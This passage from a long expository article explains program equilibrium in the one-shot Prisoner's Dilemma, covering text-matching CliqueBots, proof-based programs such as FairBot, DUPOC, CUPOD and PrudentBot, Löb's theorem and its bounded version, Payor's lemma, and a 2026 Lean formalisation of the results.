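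Mutual defection is the case in which *p* and *q* are both 0, and it does not require a punishing program. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium whether or not their texts match, because no program earns more than 0 against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that programs that ignore their inputs are in equilibrium only if their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so such programs cannot sustain anything better than mutual defection.

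Transparency therefore adds efficient equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium as long as both designers can submit DefectBot. Kalai and colleagues deliberately keep such an option because they want commitment to be voluntary, though they remark that devices supporting only efficient or fair outcomes may be desirable. In *Commitment Design*, a preliminary and incomplete draft, Xiong (2018) claims to prove that a commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this with Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem. To rule out mutual defection as an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a protocol would have to prevent at least one player from defecting unconditionally.

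Designers still have a reason to prefer CliqueBot to DefectBot. A designer who expects to face DefectBot gets 0 with either program, so she loses nothing by switching to CliqueBot, and she earns 2 if the other designer has switched too. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse can also go without a lawyer and choose to cooperate or be aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, which means that it is at least as good as any other choice whatever the other spouse does, and sometimes better. Here it is the best choice if the other spouse has also hired a flexible lawyer. Weak dominance gives designers a reason to abandon mutual defection, and in evolutionary models,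 where successful programs spread, it can allow a population to escape mutual defection. But the argument depends on all flexible lawyers recognising one another.

### One added comment

Suppose one of two designers adds the comment "version 2" to CliqueBot. The computer ignores comments, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each designer gets 0 instead of 2. Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces would turn his program into a different "type" of player. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee wrote his as a formula in recursion theory, so even the earliest versions of the idea were incompatible. Cooper and colleagues imagine two communities whose CliqueBots defect against each other because they were written independently and differ slightly.

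Both programs could strip out comments and spaces before comparing texts, but they would still defect if one designer had renamed a variable or reordered two lines. Each program could instead check whether the other behaves as it does, even if their texts differ. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that this is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs.

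Another repair is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but this can make it exploitable. Suppose a new program cooperates with its own copies and with the original CliqueBot. When it meets CliqueBot, it cooperates, but CliqueBot does not recognise it and defects, leaving the new program with −1. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore say that the list should include only programs that will cooperate in return. They object that this still requires the designers of any two cooperating programs to have explicitly anticipated each other.

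### Two incompatible cliques

Suppose that there are two versions of CliqueBot, A and B, which differ by a comment. Two designers who have never spoken each have to submit one:

| | Column submits A | Column submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row submits B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither version has an advantage over the other. If each designer picks at random, they match half the time and get 2 each, and otherwise get 0, so each expects 1 instead of 2. With ten equally likely versions, they would match one time in ten and each expect 0.2.

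If designers may randomise over programs, choosing A or B with equal probability is an equilibrium. Against an opponent who does this, either version has an expected payoff of 1. Any other program earns at most 0, because both versions defect against it. A designer can't solve the problem alone by writing a program that cooperates with both versions, since its text would match neither and it would get −1 against either.

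The designers here have no conflict of interest, and neither wants to exploit the other. When A meets B, each program has the other's complete source code, and anyone reading both could see that they do the same thing. Both still defect because they test only whether the texts match. LaVictoire and colleagues liken a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

If one designer submits A and the other submits B, the result is not an equilibrium, because either designer would gain 2 by switching to the other's version. But a designer can make that switch only by learning the other's choice before submitting. Full transparency between the programs does not help with this, because the programs read each other only after the designers have chosen them.

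### How the designers might settle on one program

Critch and colleagues argue that players who know enough about each other to reach a Nash equilibrium could often do better by using that knowledge to reveal their programs. They begin by noting that in a game played only once, no player has a reason to deviate from an equilibrium if the others play their parts, but this does not explain why anyone should expect the others to do so. Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium. Player 1 may suspect that player 2 will choose something safer, and so revise her plan. Player 2 may anticipate this and revise his. Further discussion can change the plans again, and nothing guarantees that they will converge, let alone on the mediator's recommendation.

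If the plans converge, each player must understand what the other will do. Critch and colleagues question why players who can achieve this would settle for a poor equilibrium of the original game. The players could change their internal rules so that they cooperate without being exploitable, then reveal the changes through the same process by which they came to understand each other. Critch and colleagues intend the argument to apply to institutions and self-modifying software.

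The argument works less well for the Prisoner's Dilemma than for some other games. Defection is the best action whatever the other player does, so two players can reach mutual defection while knowing nothing about each other. They may have no shared understanding that they could use to do better. In a stag hunt, players need to know what to expect of each other, but mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium, and they can reach it without revealing any programs. The argument is strongest where equilibrium play depends on beliefs about the other player and is still inefficient, as in the fighting game with two styles. In that game's only Nash equilibrium, each player picks a style at random because the other does, and each expects a payoff of 2, although a shared lottery could give them 5.

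Even in such a game, a player can know what another will do without knowing its program. Nash play requires correct beliefs about the other player's action. A program equilibrium also depends on how the other program would have responded to a different text, and on whether the program on display is the one that will run. A player might correctly predict an old acquaintance's move without being able to verify either. Critch and colleagues claim only that transparency about actions would "often" allow transparency about programs, and they don't say how often.

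The original difficulty also returns when the designers choose their programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between designers, so each designer needs a reason to expect a particular program from the other. Even designers who understand each other's organisations perfectly may not know whether to submit A or B. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that discussions between fully transparent players might fail to converge, but reply that programs that reason about each other with proofs can sometimes replace an endless regress of expectations with a single proof. Such a proof determines what two given programs do when they meet. It does not explain why both designers chose programs of that kind when two DefectBots would also have been in equilibrium. Programs that tolerate differences in wording do, however, leave the designers less to agree on.

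A more ordinary solution is for the players to talk before the game. Kalai and colleagues compare their devices to the contracts in an estate agent's office, where a buyer and a seller can each choose from many contracts to sign, but the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the buyer and seller choosing the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely if the two can talk, even if nothing they say is binding.

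Talk of this kind is more credible than a promise to cooperate in the original game. A player who promises to cooperate and is believed can get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. A designer who promises to submit version A and is believed gets 2 by keeping the promise and at most 0 by breaking it. A designer who secretly plans to submit DefectBot gains nothing by persuading the other to submit A, because A defects against DefectBot. Two designers who want the same outcome therefore only need to share one program text and agree to submit it. Agreeing may be harder if each proposes a program that gives its own side the larger share.

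## Cooperation through proofs about the other program

A program could try to prove, from the other program's text, that the other will cooperate, instead of comparing the two texts as CliqueBot does. Such a proof depends on what the other program does when it runs, so comments, variable names and even the programming language need not matter.

### Proofs and provability

A formal proof is a string of symbols that derives a conclusion from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. The standard system in this field is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and their inputs as numbers, which turns "this program cooperates when it receives that text" into a statement of arithmetic. Critch and colleagues emphasise that this works for programs in any language.

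A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally take Peano Arithmetic to be sound, and the protection against exploitation described below depends on its soundness.

Proofs are strings too, so logicians can encode them as numbers. So for every sentence P there is an arithmetic sentence □P (read "box P") that is true exactly when the system has a proof of P. The sentence □ₖP is true exactly when the system has a proof of P with at most k symbols. P can be true while □P is false, because some true sentences have no proof. If the system is sound, then □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") is true for every P, but it doesn't follow that the system can prove □P → P.

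### FairBot and DUPOC

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced, cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. No computer could run FairBot in this form, since the search would never end if there were no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat it as a logical formula. DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is a version that always finishes, because it stops after the last string of k symbols:

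```
DUPOC(k)(opponent_text):
    for each string of at most k symbols:
        if the string is a valid proof that
           the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
            return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof of cooperation. It cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough for the proof to fit. DUPOC(10) defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof can't be written in ten symbols. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion symbols, or around 200,000 pages, would be more than enough to prove an equally simple fact about DefectBot.

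### DUPOC against itself

The outcome is less obvious when DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the other program finds a proof that this program finds a proof, and so on without end. No finite proof could show all of that, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect.

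Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty this question at several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted defection. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them, like Critch, at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs would cooperate because it would be better for them.

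Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate when k is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the corresponding result for FairBot, in an unpublished draft. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent at first. If there is a proof of cooperation, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes its conclusion true. If there is no proof, both defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the proof exists.

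### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic, or a system that extends it, proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P rules out only that the system proves P when P is false, and one might expect a good system to be able to prove that about itself. Critch illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", Löb's theorem would immediately give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

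Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is defined to cooperate with itself if P has a proof. The system can verify this from the definition, so it can prove □P → P without assuming its own soundness. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P, so FairBot cooperates with itself.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- **Necessitation:** if the system proves A, it also proves □A, because it can check the proof of A.
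- **Distribution:** the system proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- **Inner necessitation:** the system proves □A → □□A, which is necessitation carried out inside the system.

It also uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself, much as a program can obtain its own text by quining. Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The proof then goes as follows:

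1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then □Ψ → P is provable, because it is equivalent to Ψ. By inner necessitation, □Ψ is provable as well. By distribution, P is provable. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □P.
2. FairBot's definition gives □P → P. Combining this with □Ψ → □P gives □Ψ → P.
3. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. By necessitation, the system proves □Ψ. Since it has also proved □Ψ → P, it proves P.

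The argument uses FairBot's definition only in step 2. It avoids what looks like an endless regress of proofs about proofs by using one sentence that refers to itself.

The same argument does not prove that FairBot defects against itself, because FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. CUPOD(k) does defect when it finds a proof of defection, so the argument shows that two copies with a large k defect instead of cooperating.

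### Proofs of limited length

The proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might have more than k symbols, so the theorem does not settle what DUPOC(k) does. The steps above also add length, partly because showing that a proof of a given length exists takes a further proof, which may be longer than the original. Critch's "parametric bounded" version of the theorem keeps track of these lengths.

Let P(k) be a sentence about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then P(k) is true. The bounded theorem states that there is then some threshold such that the system proves P(k) for all k above it. The theorem needs the following conditions:

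- The system can represent every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
- The limit f(k) grows fast enough. If the system needs at most E(n) symbols to verify a proof of n symbols, then f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(*c* log k), for every constant *c*.

Critch argues that E(n) should be roughly proportional to n for practical proof software. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

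To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let P(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) be k. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates. The system can prove this from the code, and k grows faster than log k, so by the theorem both copies cooperate for every k above the threshold. Since DUPOC(k) cooperates only when its search succeeds, a proof of at most k symbols must exist.

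Logarithms appear because one proof can cover all values of k, and writing a particular k takes only about log k symbols (40 binary digits when k is a trillion). Critch chooses a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f(k). For each k, he takes a sentence Ψ(k) equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then P(k)". Repeating steps 1 to 3 with these limits gives a single proof, of some fixed length N, that Ψ(k) holds for all sufficiently large k. Substituting a particular k at the end gives a proof of Ψ(k) with about 2N + log k symbols plus a constant. This is less than g(k) for large enough k, so step 4 works too.

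The theorem does not specify how large k has to be. Critch and colleagues describe calculating the proof lengths involved and the budget each program needs as open problems.

The result also extends to programs that randomise. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. Critch and colleagues show that when the search limit is large and *q* is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, or 0.81 if the two programs randomise independently.

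### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a related result with a shorter proof. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states it as follows: if the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof has four steps:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, whether or not x is provable. The system therefore proves x → (□x → x).
2. By necessitation and distribution, it proves □x → □(□x → x).
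3. Combining this with the assumption gives □x → x.
4. By necessitation, the system proves □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives x.

This proof needs neither a self-referential sentence like Ψ nor inner necessitation. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post that uses the lemma to prove cooperation within a group, estimates that this approach is about three times as efficient in proof length and complexity.

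However, Payor's lemma does not apply directly to FairBot or DUPOC. Their code gives □x → x, where x is "both programs cooperate", while the lemma assumes □(□x → x) → x. A program meets that assumption if it cooperates when it finds a proof of □x → x instead of a proof of x. The lemma then shows that two such programs cooperate. If the proof search is unlimited, no opponent can exploit such a program, although one way to show this still uses Löb's theorem. By that theorem, a proof of □x → x guarantees a proof of x, so if the proof system is sound, both programs cooperate.

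Payor's lemma is therefore a shorter route to cooperation between programs designed to use it, but Löb's theorem is still needed to explain DUPOC. *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, says the lemma may also generalise to probabilistic settings where Löb's theorem fails, which would allow similar cooperation under uncertainty.

### Why no opponent can exploit DUPOC

DUPOC(k) cooperates only after finding a valid proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate, so DUPOC(k) never gets −1, for any k and any opponent.

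Two copies of DUPOC(k) therefore form a program equilibrium once k is large enough for them to cooperate. Each designer then gets 2. A designer who switches to another program could get 3 only if that program defected while DUPOC(k) cooperated, which is impossible. The designer can get at most 2 by switching, when both programs cooperate.

The guarantee holds only if the proof system is sound, the proof checker is correct, and the opponent runs the code it displays.

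### Programs with different texts

Barasz and colleagues also prove the result for two FairBots with different texts. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The definitions of the two programs give □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then each of A and B is provable, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B".

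The two programs can be written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different systems. They still cooperate if some common system can carry out the argument above and each program's own system proves everything the common system proves. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one program's system includes the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other's includes the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two still cooperate, but the second system is unsound, so the program that uses it loses its guarantee against exploitation.

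Critch extends the result to bounded programs with different search limits. He calls a program "G-fair" if it is sure to cooperate whenever there is a proof of length at most k + G(ℓ) that its opponent cooperates with it. Here k is the program's own search limit, and G(ℓ) is an allowance that depends on the length ℓ of the opponent's source code, because proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if both their limits are above some threshold and G grows fast enough. If verifying a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough. For an opponent with 1,000 symbols, that allowance is 7 million symbols.

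Two designers who have never spoken can therefore each write their own G-fair program and get a payoff of 2, if both programs allow a large enough proof search.

The opponent's cooperation must also be "legible", Critch and colleagues' term for cooperation that DUPOC can verify within its search limit. Suppose a program checks a trillion numbers for a counterexample to some conjecture and cooperates if it finds none. Even if the program always cooperates, DUPOC(k) defects if the shortest proof of this exceeds k symbols. DUPOC(k) then gets 3 and the other program gets −1. Designers therefore have a reason to write code that others can easily analyse.

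Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could do something similar by signing a "cooperative affidavit". Suppose two institutions each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will cooperate, and have inspected each other thoroughly enough to confirm this. They sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Each institution reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and therefore cooperates. Unlike a contract, the document adds no means of enforcement. The institutions' reasoning is circular, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid for programs. Critch and colleagues only conjecture that a proof closer to the affidavit's reasoning exists, so for institutions the argument is an analogy.

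### Proving a conditional

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, whatever DUPOC itself does. A designer might prefer a program that asks whether its own cooperation will be returned. CIMCIC(k), short for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent", does this:

```
CIMCIC(k)(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates with the opponent,
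        then the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC(k)":
        return COOPERATE
    else:
        return DEFECT
```

CIMCIC is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has found a proof that its cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation. If the proof system is sound, this implication is true, so the opponent cooperates too.

Two copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate when k is large, even though each is willing to cooperate only if the other does. Suppose there is a short proof that both cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the conditional that each program searches for, because "if X, then Y" follows from Y. Critch and colleagues limit the original proof to k/2, which leaves enough room for the extra lines. Both programs therefore find the longer proof and cooperate. Since a short proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that they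 do cooperate. The same argument shows that CIMCIC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k).

CIMCIC's conditional wording may make little difference to its behaviour. In the main eight-program library that Duclaux and colleagues studied, CIMCIC and DUPOC acted identically against every opponent, although a few of these outcomes rely on an unproved assumption about proof lengths.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

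FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both of the following:

- the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test. The table compares the payoffs of FairBot and PrudentBot, with their own payoff first:

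| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot uses PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, to search for a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot. It needs the extra axiom to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that there is no such proof requires showing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both of its tests, two PrudentBots would no longer cooperate.

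Barasz and colleagues also show that, within the class of proof-based programs they study, a program that considers only how its opponent treats it can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program must therefore test its opponent against a third program.

Whether PrudentBot is an improvement depends on whose payoff counts. Its designer gains 1 by defecting against CooperateBot, while CooperateBot's designer loses 3. Critch and colleagues argue in its favour that, in a population where successful programs spread, PrudentBots could eventually eliminate CooperateBots, leaving DefectBots with fewer programs to exploit.

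It is also unclear whether PrudentBot keeps its advantages when its proof search is limited. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with suitable limits. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with the same limit k for both tests, and found that whether two copies cooperate depends on an open question about how briefly a formal system can prove that it has no short contradictions.

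### The cost of searching

Checking a proof is fast, but finding one by trying every string is slow. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of 20 characters, and each additional character multiplies the number by 100. Caspar Oesterheld has argued that programs could cooperate with much less computation by simulating each other.

Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded theorem does not depend on the order in which a program tries the strings. If two copies of DUPOC try the known proof of their mutual cooperation first, both finish in a fraction of a second. More generally, a program could start with the kinds of proof most likely to succeed, as existing proof software does.

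This reply works best when the designers know roughly what opponents to expect, because the details of the proof depend on how the two programs work. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for different implementations. Trying the likeliest proofs first also doesn't shorten a search that fails, so DUPOC(k) as defined above still has to try every string before it defects against DefectBot. A designer could shorten some of these searches by also letting the program stop when it finds a proof that the opponent defects. If the system is sound, this would not change the program's action, because there could be no proof that the same opponent cooperates. But some opponents have no short proof of either cooperation or defection, and the program would still have to complete the full search against them.

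### What computers have checked

Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program that calculates how FairBot, PrudentBot and similar programs act towards one another. It can run tournaments between dozens of them, but it treats each as having unlimited time to search for proofs, and it calculates the outcomes without running those searches.

In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues formalised the bounded theory in Lean 4, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The formalisation took about two months, runs to around 159,000 lines and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which Lean checks the same way as human-written code. Readers still have to trust that the ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length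 and of what it means for a program to play an action, capture what the researchers intended.

The checked results include mutual cooperation between two copies of DUPOC(k) for all sufficiently large k. They also fill a gap in the earlier argument, where Critch and colleagues assumed that verifying a proof inside the system takes a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for one specific system, that the number grows no faster than the 16th power of the length. That proof takes up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length grows like a power of log k. The 16th power of such a length is still a power of log k, which is far smaller than k when k is large.

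However, "eventually" may require a very large k. Even the 16th power of log₂ k remains larger than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². This is only an upper bound on the resources required, and the programs may cooperate with much smaller limits, but the proof does not show this for any practical limit.

Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what the programs do rather than running the searches, which they describe as "computationally impractical". Critch and colleagues had asked for a working DUPOC with a more efficient search, and conjectured that two copies could find their proof and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. The Lean formalisation doesn't test that conjecture.

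## When proof-searching agents fail to cooperate

DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also study the opposite design, CUPOD(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection":

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent_text):
    for each string of at most k symbols:
        if the string is a valid proof that
           the opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
            return DEFECT
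    return COOPERATE
```

When k is large, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other and get 0 each, while two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate and get 2 each. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC. CUPOD(k) defects only after finding a proof that its opponent defects, so if the proof system is sound, it never exploits a cooperator and never gets 3. DUPOC(k) gets 3 from any cooperator whose cooperation it cannot prove.

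### Why two CUPODs defect

Two CUPODs defect against each other, because their proof searches succeed for the same reason that DUPOC's does. Critch and colleagues use the name "no-proof conjecture" for the false claim that both searches would fail and the CUPODs would cooperate. The conjecture is plausible because, as with DUPOC, a proof about two copies seems to need an endless regress of proofs about proofs.

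The bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to any sentence P(k) for which the system can prove that if P(k) has a short enough proof, then P(k) is true. Let P(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)" and let the limit on proof length, f(k), be k. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and defects, which makes P(k) true. The system can prove this from the code, so by the theorem P(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

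This is the proof for DUPOC with "defects" in place of "cooperates". The theorem does not involve payoffs, which appear nowhere in either program. It leads to whichever action a program takes when it finds a proof, which for CUPOD is defection.

The result is different if k is too small for any proof. Duclaux and colleagues measure length so that a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. The sentence "the opponent defects against CUPOD(10)" already exceeds CUPOD(10)'s limit, so CUPOD(10) always cooperates. Two copies of it get 2 each. If both designers raise the limit far enough, the programs get 0 each. The programs have each other's complete text in both cases, so they do worse only because they can work out more from it.

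However, a tiny limit is not a good way to secure cooperation. CUPOD(10) also cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1. CUPOD(10⁹) can find a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too and gets 0, but the longer search also makes it defect against its own copy. Two copies of CUPOD(10) are not a program equilibrium, because either designer could submit DefectBot instead and get 3.

Two CUPODs with a large k are not in equilibrium either. If one designer submits CooperateBot instead, the other's CUPOD(k) finds no proof of defection, since CooperateBot doesn't defect, and so it cooperates. Both designers then get 2 instead of 0. Unlike two designers who submit DefectBot, each of the CUPOD designers could gain by switching alone, but they may not realise that their programs will defect. Critch and colleagues have such cases in mind when they propose studying programs whose designers are not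 in equilibrium.

A designer who knows that the opponent is CUPOD(k) can do better still, because CUPOD(k) cooperates with a defector if the shortest proof of its defection has more than k symbols. The designer can therefore get 3 by submitting a program that defects but is too hard to analyse, whereas DUPOC gives designers a reason to write clear code.

### A conditional version that always defects

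CUPOD asks whether the opponent defects, whatever CUPOD itself does. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that is meant to defect only if cooperating would get it exploited. They call it DIMCID(k), for "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection from the opponent":

```
DIMCID(k)(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that
       "if DIMCID(k) cooperates with the opponent,
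        then the opponent defects against DIMCID(k)":
        return DEFECT
    else:
        return COOPERATE
```

Two copies of DIMCID(k) provably defect against each other when k is large, and so do DIMCID(k) and CUPOD(k). The proof for two copies of DIMCID(k) is the one for two copies of CIMCIC(k) with defection in place of cooperation. When the opponent is CUPOD(k), a short proof of mutual defection also gives CUPOD(k) the proof it searches for, that DIMCID(k) defects.

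Critch and colleagues also gave readers an exercise, marked "easy", whose answer was that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. When k is large enough, DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. The mistake comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. The argument goes as follows:

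1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects against some opponent.
2. This proof shows that "DIMCID(k) cooperates" is false. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, then the opponent defects".
3. DIMCID(k) finds this longer proof and defects.
4. A short proof that DIMCID(k) defects would therefore make it true that DIMCID(k) defects. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID(k) defects when k is large.

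This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does. DIMCID, which was meant to defect only in self-defence, therefore behaves exactly like DefectBot once its search limit is high enough, and scores 3 against CooperateBot. The result also settles how DIMCID plays against DUPOC, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID(k) defects, so DUPOC(k) cannot find a proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, and therefore defects too.

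CIMCIC, the conditional version of DUPOC, avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC(k) defects would also prove the conditional it searches for, and finding that proof would make CIMCIC(k) cooperate. The original proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system cannot contain it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the true mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID ("Defect If My Defection Implies Defection"), not DIMCID. DIMDID cooperates with CooperateBot, but two copies of it still defect against each other when k is large.

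### Institutions that open themselves to inspection

Critch and colleagues think that institutions could fail in the same way as two CUPODs. Suppose two institutions cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict what it will do, and each would defect if it were confident that the other would. If they then open themselves to thorough inspection, each may predict that the other will defect and defect for that reason, which makes both predictions correct.

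They therefore suggest that institutions consider changing their policies before revealing their inner workings, deliberately or not. An institution that cooperates unless it expects defection would instead cooperate only once it knows the other will cooperate. If institutions with this new policy inspected each other, a prediction of cooperation would be self-fulfilling.

This result is a theorem about programs and applies to institutions only by analogy. Two CUPODs can always read each other's text, and a longer search turns their cooperation into defection. Opening an institution to inspection would have the same effect only if it let the other side work out much more about the institution's behaviour. Real cases would also be hard to identify. Critch and colleagues mention economic models in which currency crises happen because people expect them, but they also quote Paul Krugman's 1996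 warning that such crises are very difficult to distinguish from ones that reasonable worries made inevitable. Similarly, two institutions that stopped cooperating after an inspection might have defected because of what it revealed about their intentions.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

When DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, while CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects. If the proof system is sound, there are three possibilities:

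- DUPOC(k) finds its proof, and both cooperate.
- CUPOD(k) finds its proof, and both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

The two programs cannot both find a proof, because DUPOC(k) would then cooperate with a defector. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that neither program finds a proof when k is large, but they listed the question as an open problem.

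A natural argument for the conjecture uses symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, so the two programs should take opposite actions. Since DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects.

Critch and colleagues explain that this argument has a gap, because swapping the two words in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. Suppose the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, and proofs about programs that output 1 tend to be slightly longer than the matching proofs about programs that output 0. For some k, a proof that one program cooperates might then fit within k symbols while the mirror-image proof that the other defects does not, so one search could succeed and the other fail.

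Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system, called S, that treats the two actions exactly alike. S consists of Peano Arithmetic with two additional symbols, one for each action. Its only axiom about them is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. The proof that DUPOC and CUPOD take opposite actions then has four steps:

1. Take any proof in S and swap the two action symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain these symbols, so they stay the same. S includes the axiom about the actions in both orders, so swapping the symbols turns one version into the other. The result is therefore a valid proof of the swapped sentence, with exactly the same length.
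2. Swap the actions in a program's code too, including in the sentences it tries to prove. By step 1, the original program finds a proof within k symbols exactly when the swapped program does.
3. It follows that swapping the actions in both programs swaps the actions they play against each other.
4. Swapping the actions turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k) and CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k). The same two programs are still playing each other, so each must take the same action as before. By step 3, however, the program that now plays as CUPOD(k) takes the opposite of the action that DUPOC(k) took. CUPOD(k) and DUPOC(k) therefore take opposite actions.

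Step 2 needs care because sentences in arithmetic refer to programs by number. Swapping the action symbols would leave an ordinary number unchanged, so a swapped sentence would still refer to the original program. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program with an expression that contains the action symbols, so swapping them turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

Since DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. This holds for every k, not only large ones. However, the proof applies only to S, so the question remains open for proof systems that treat the two actions differently.

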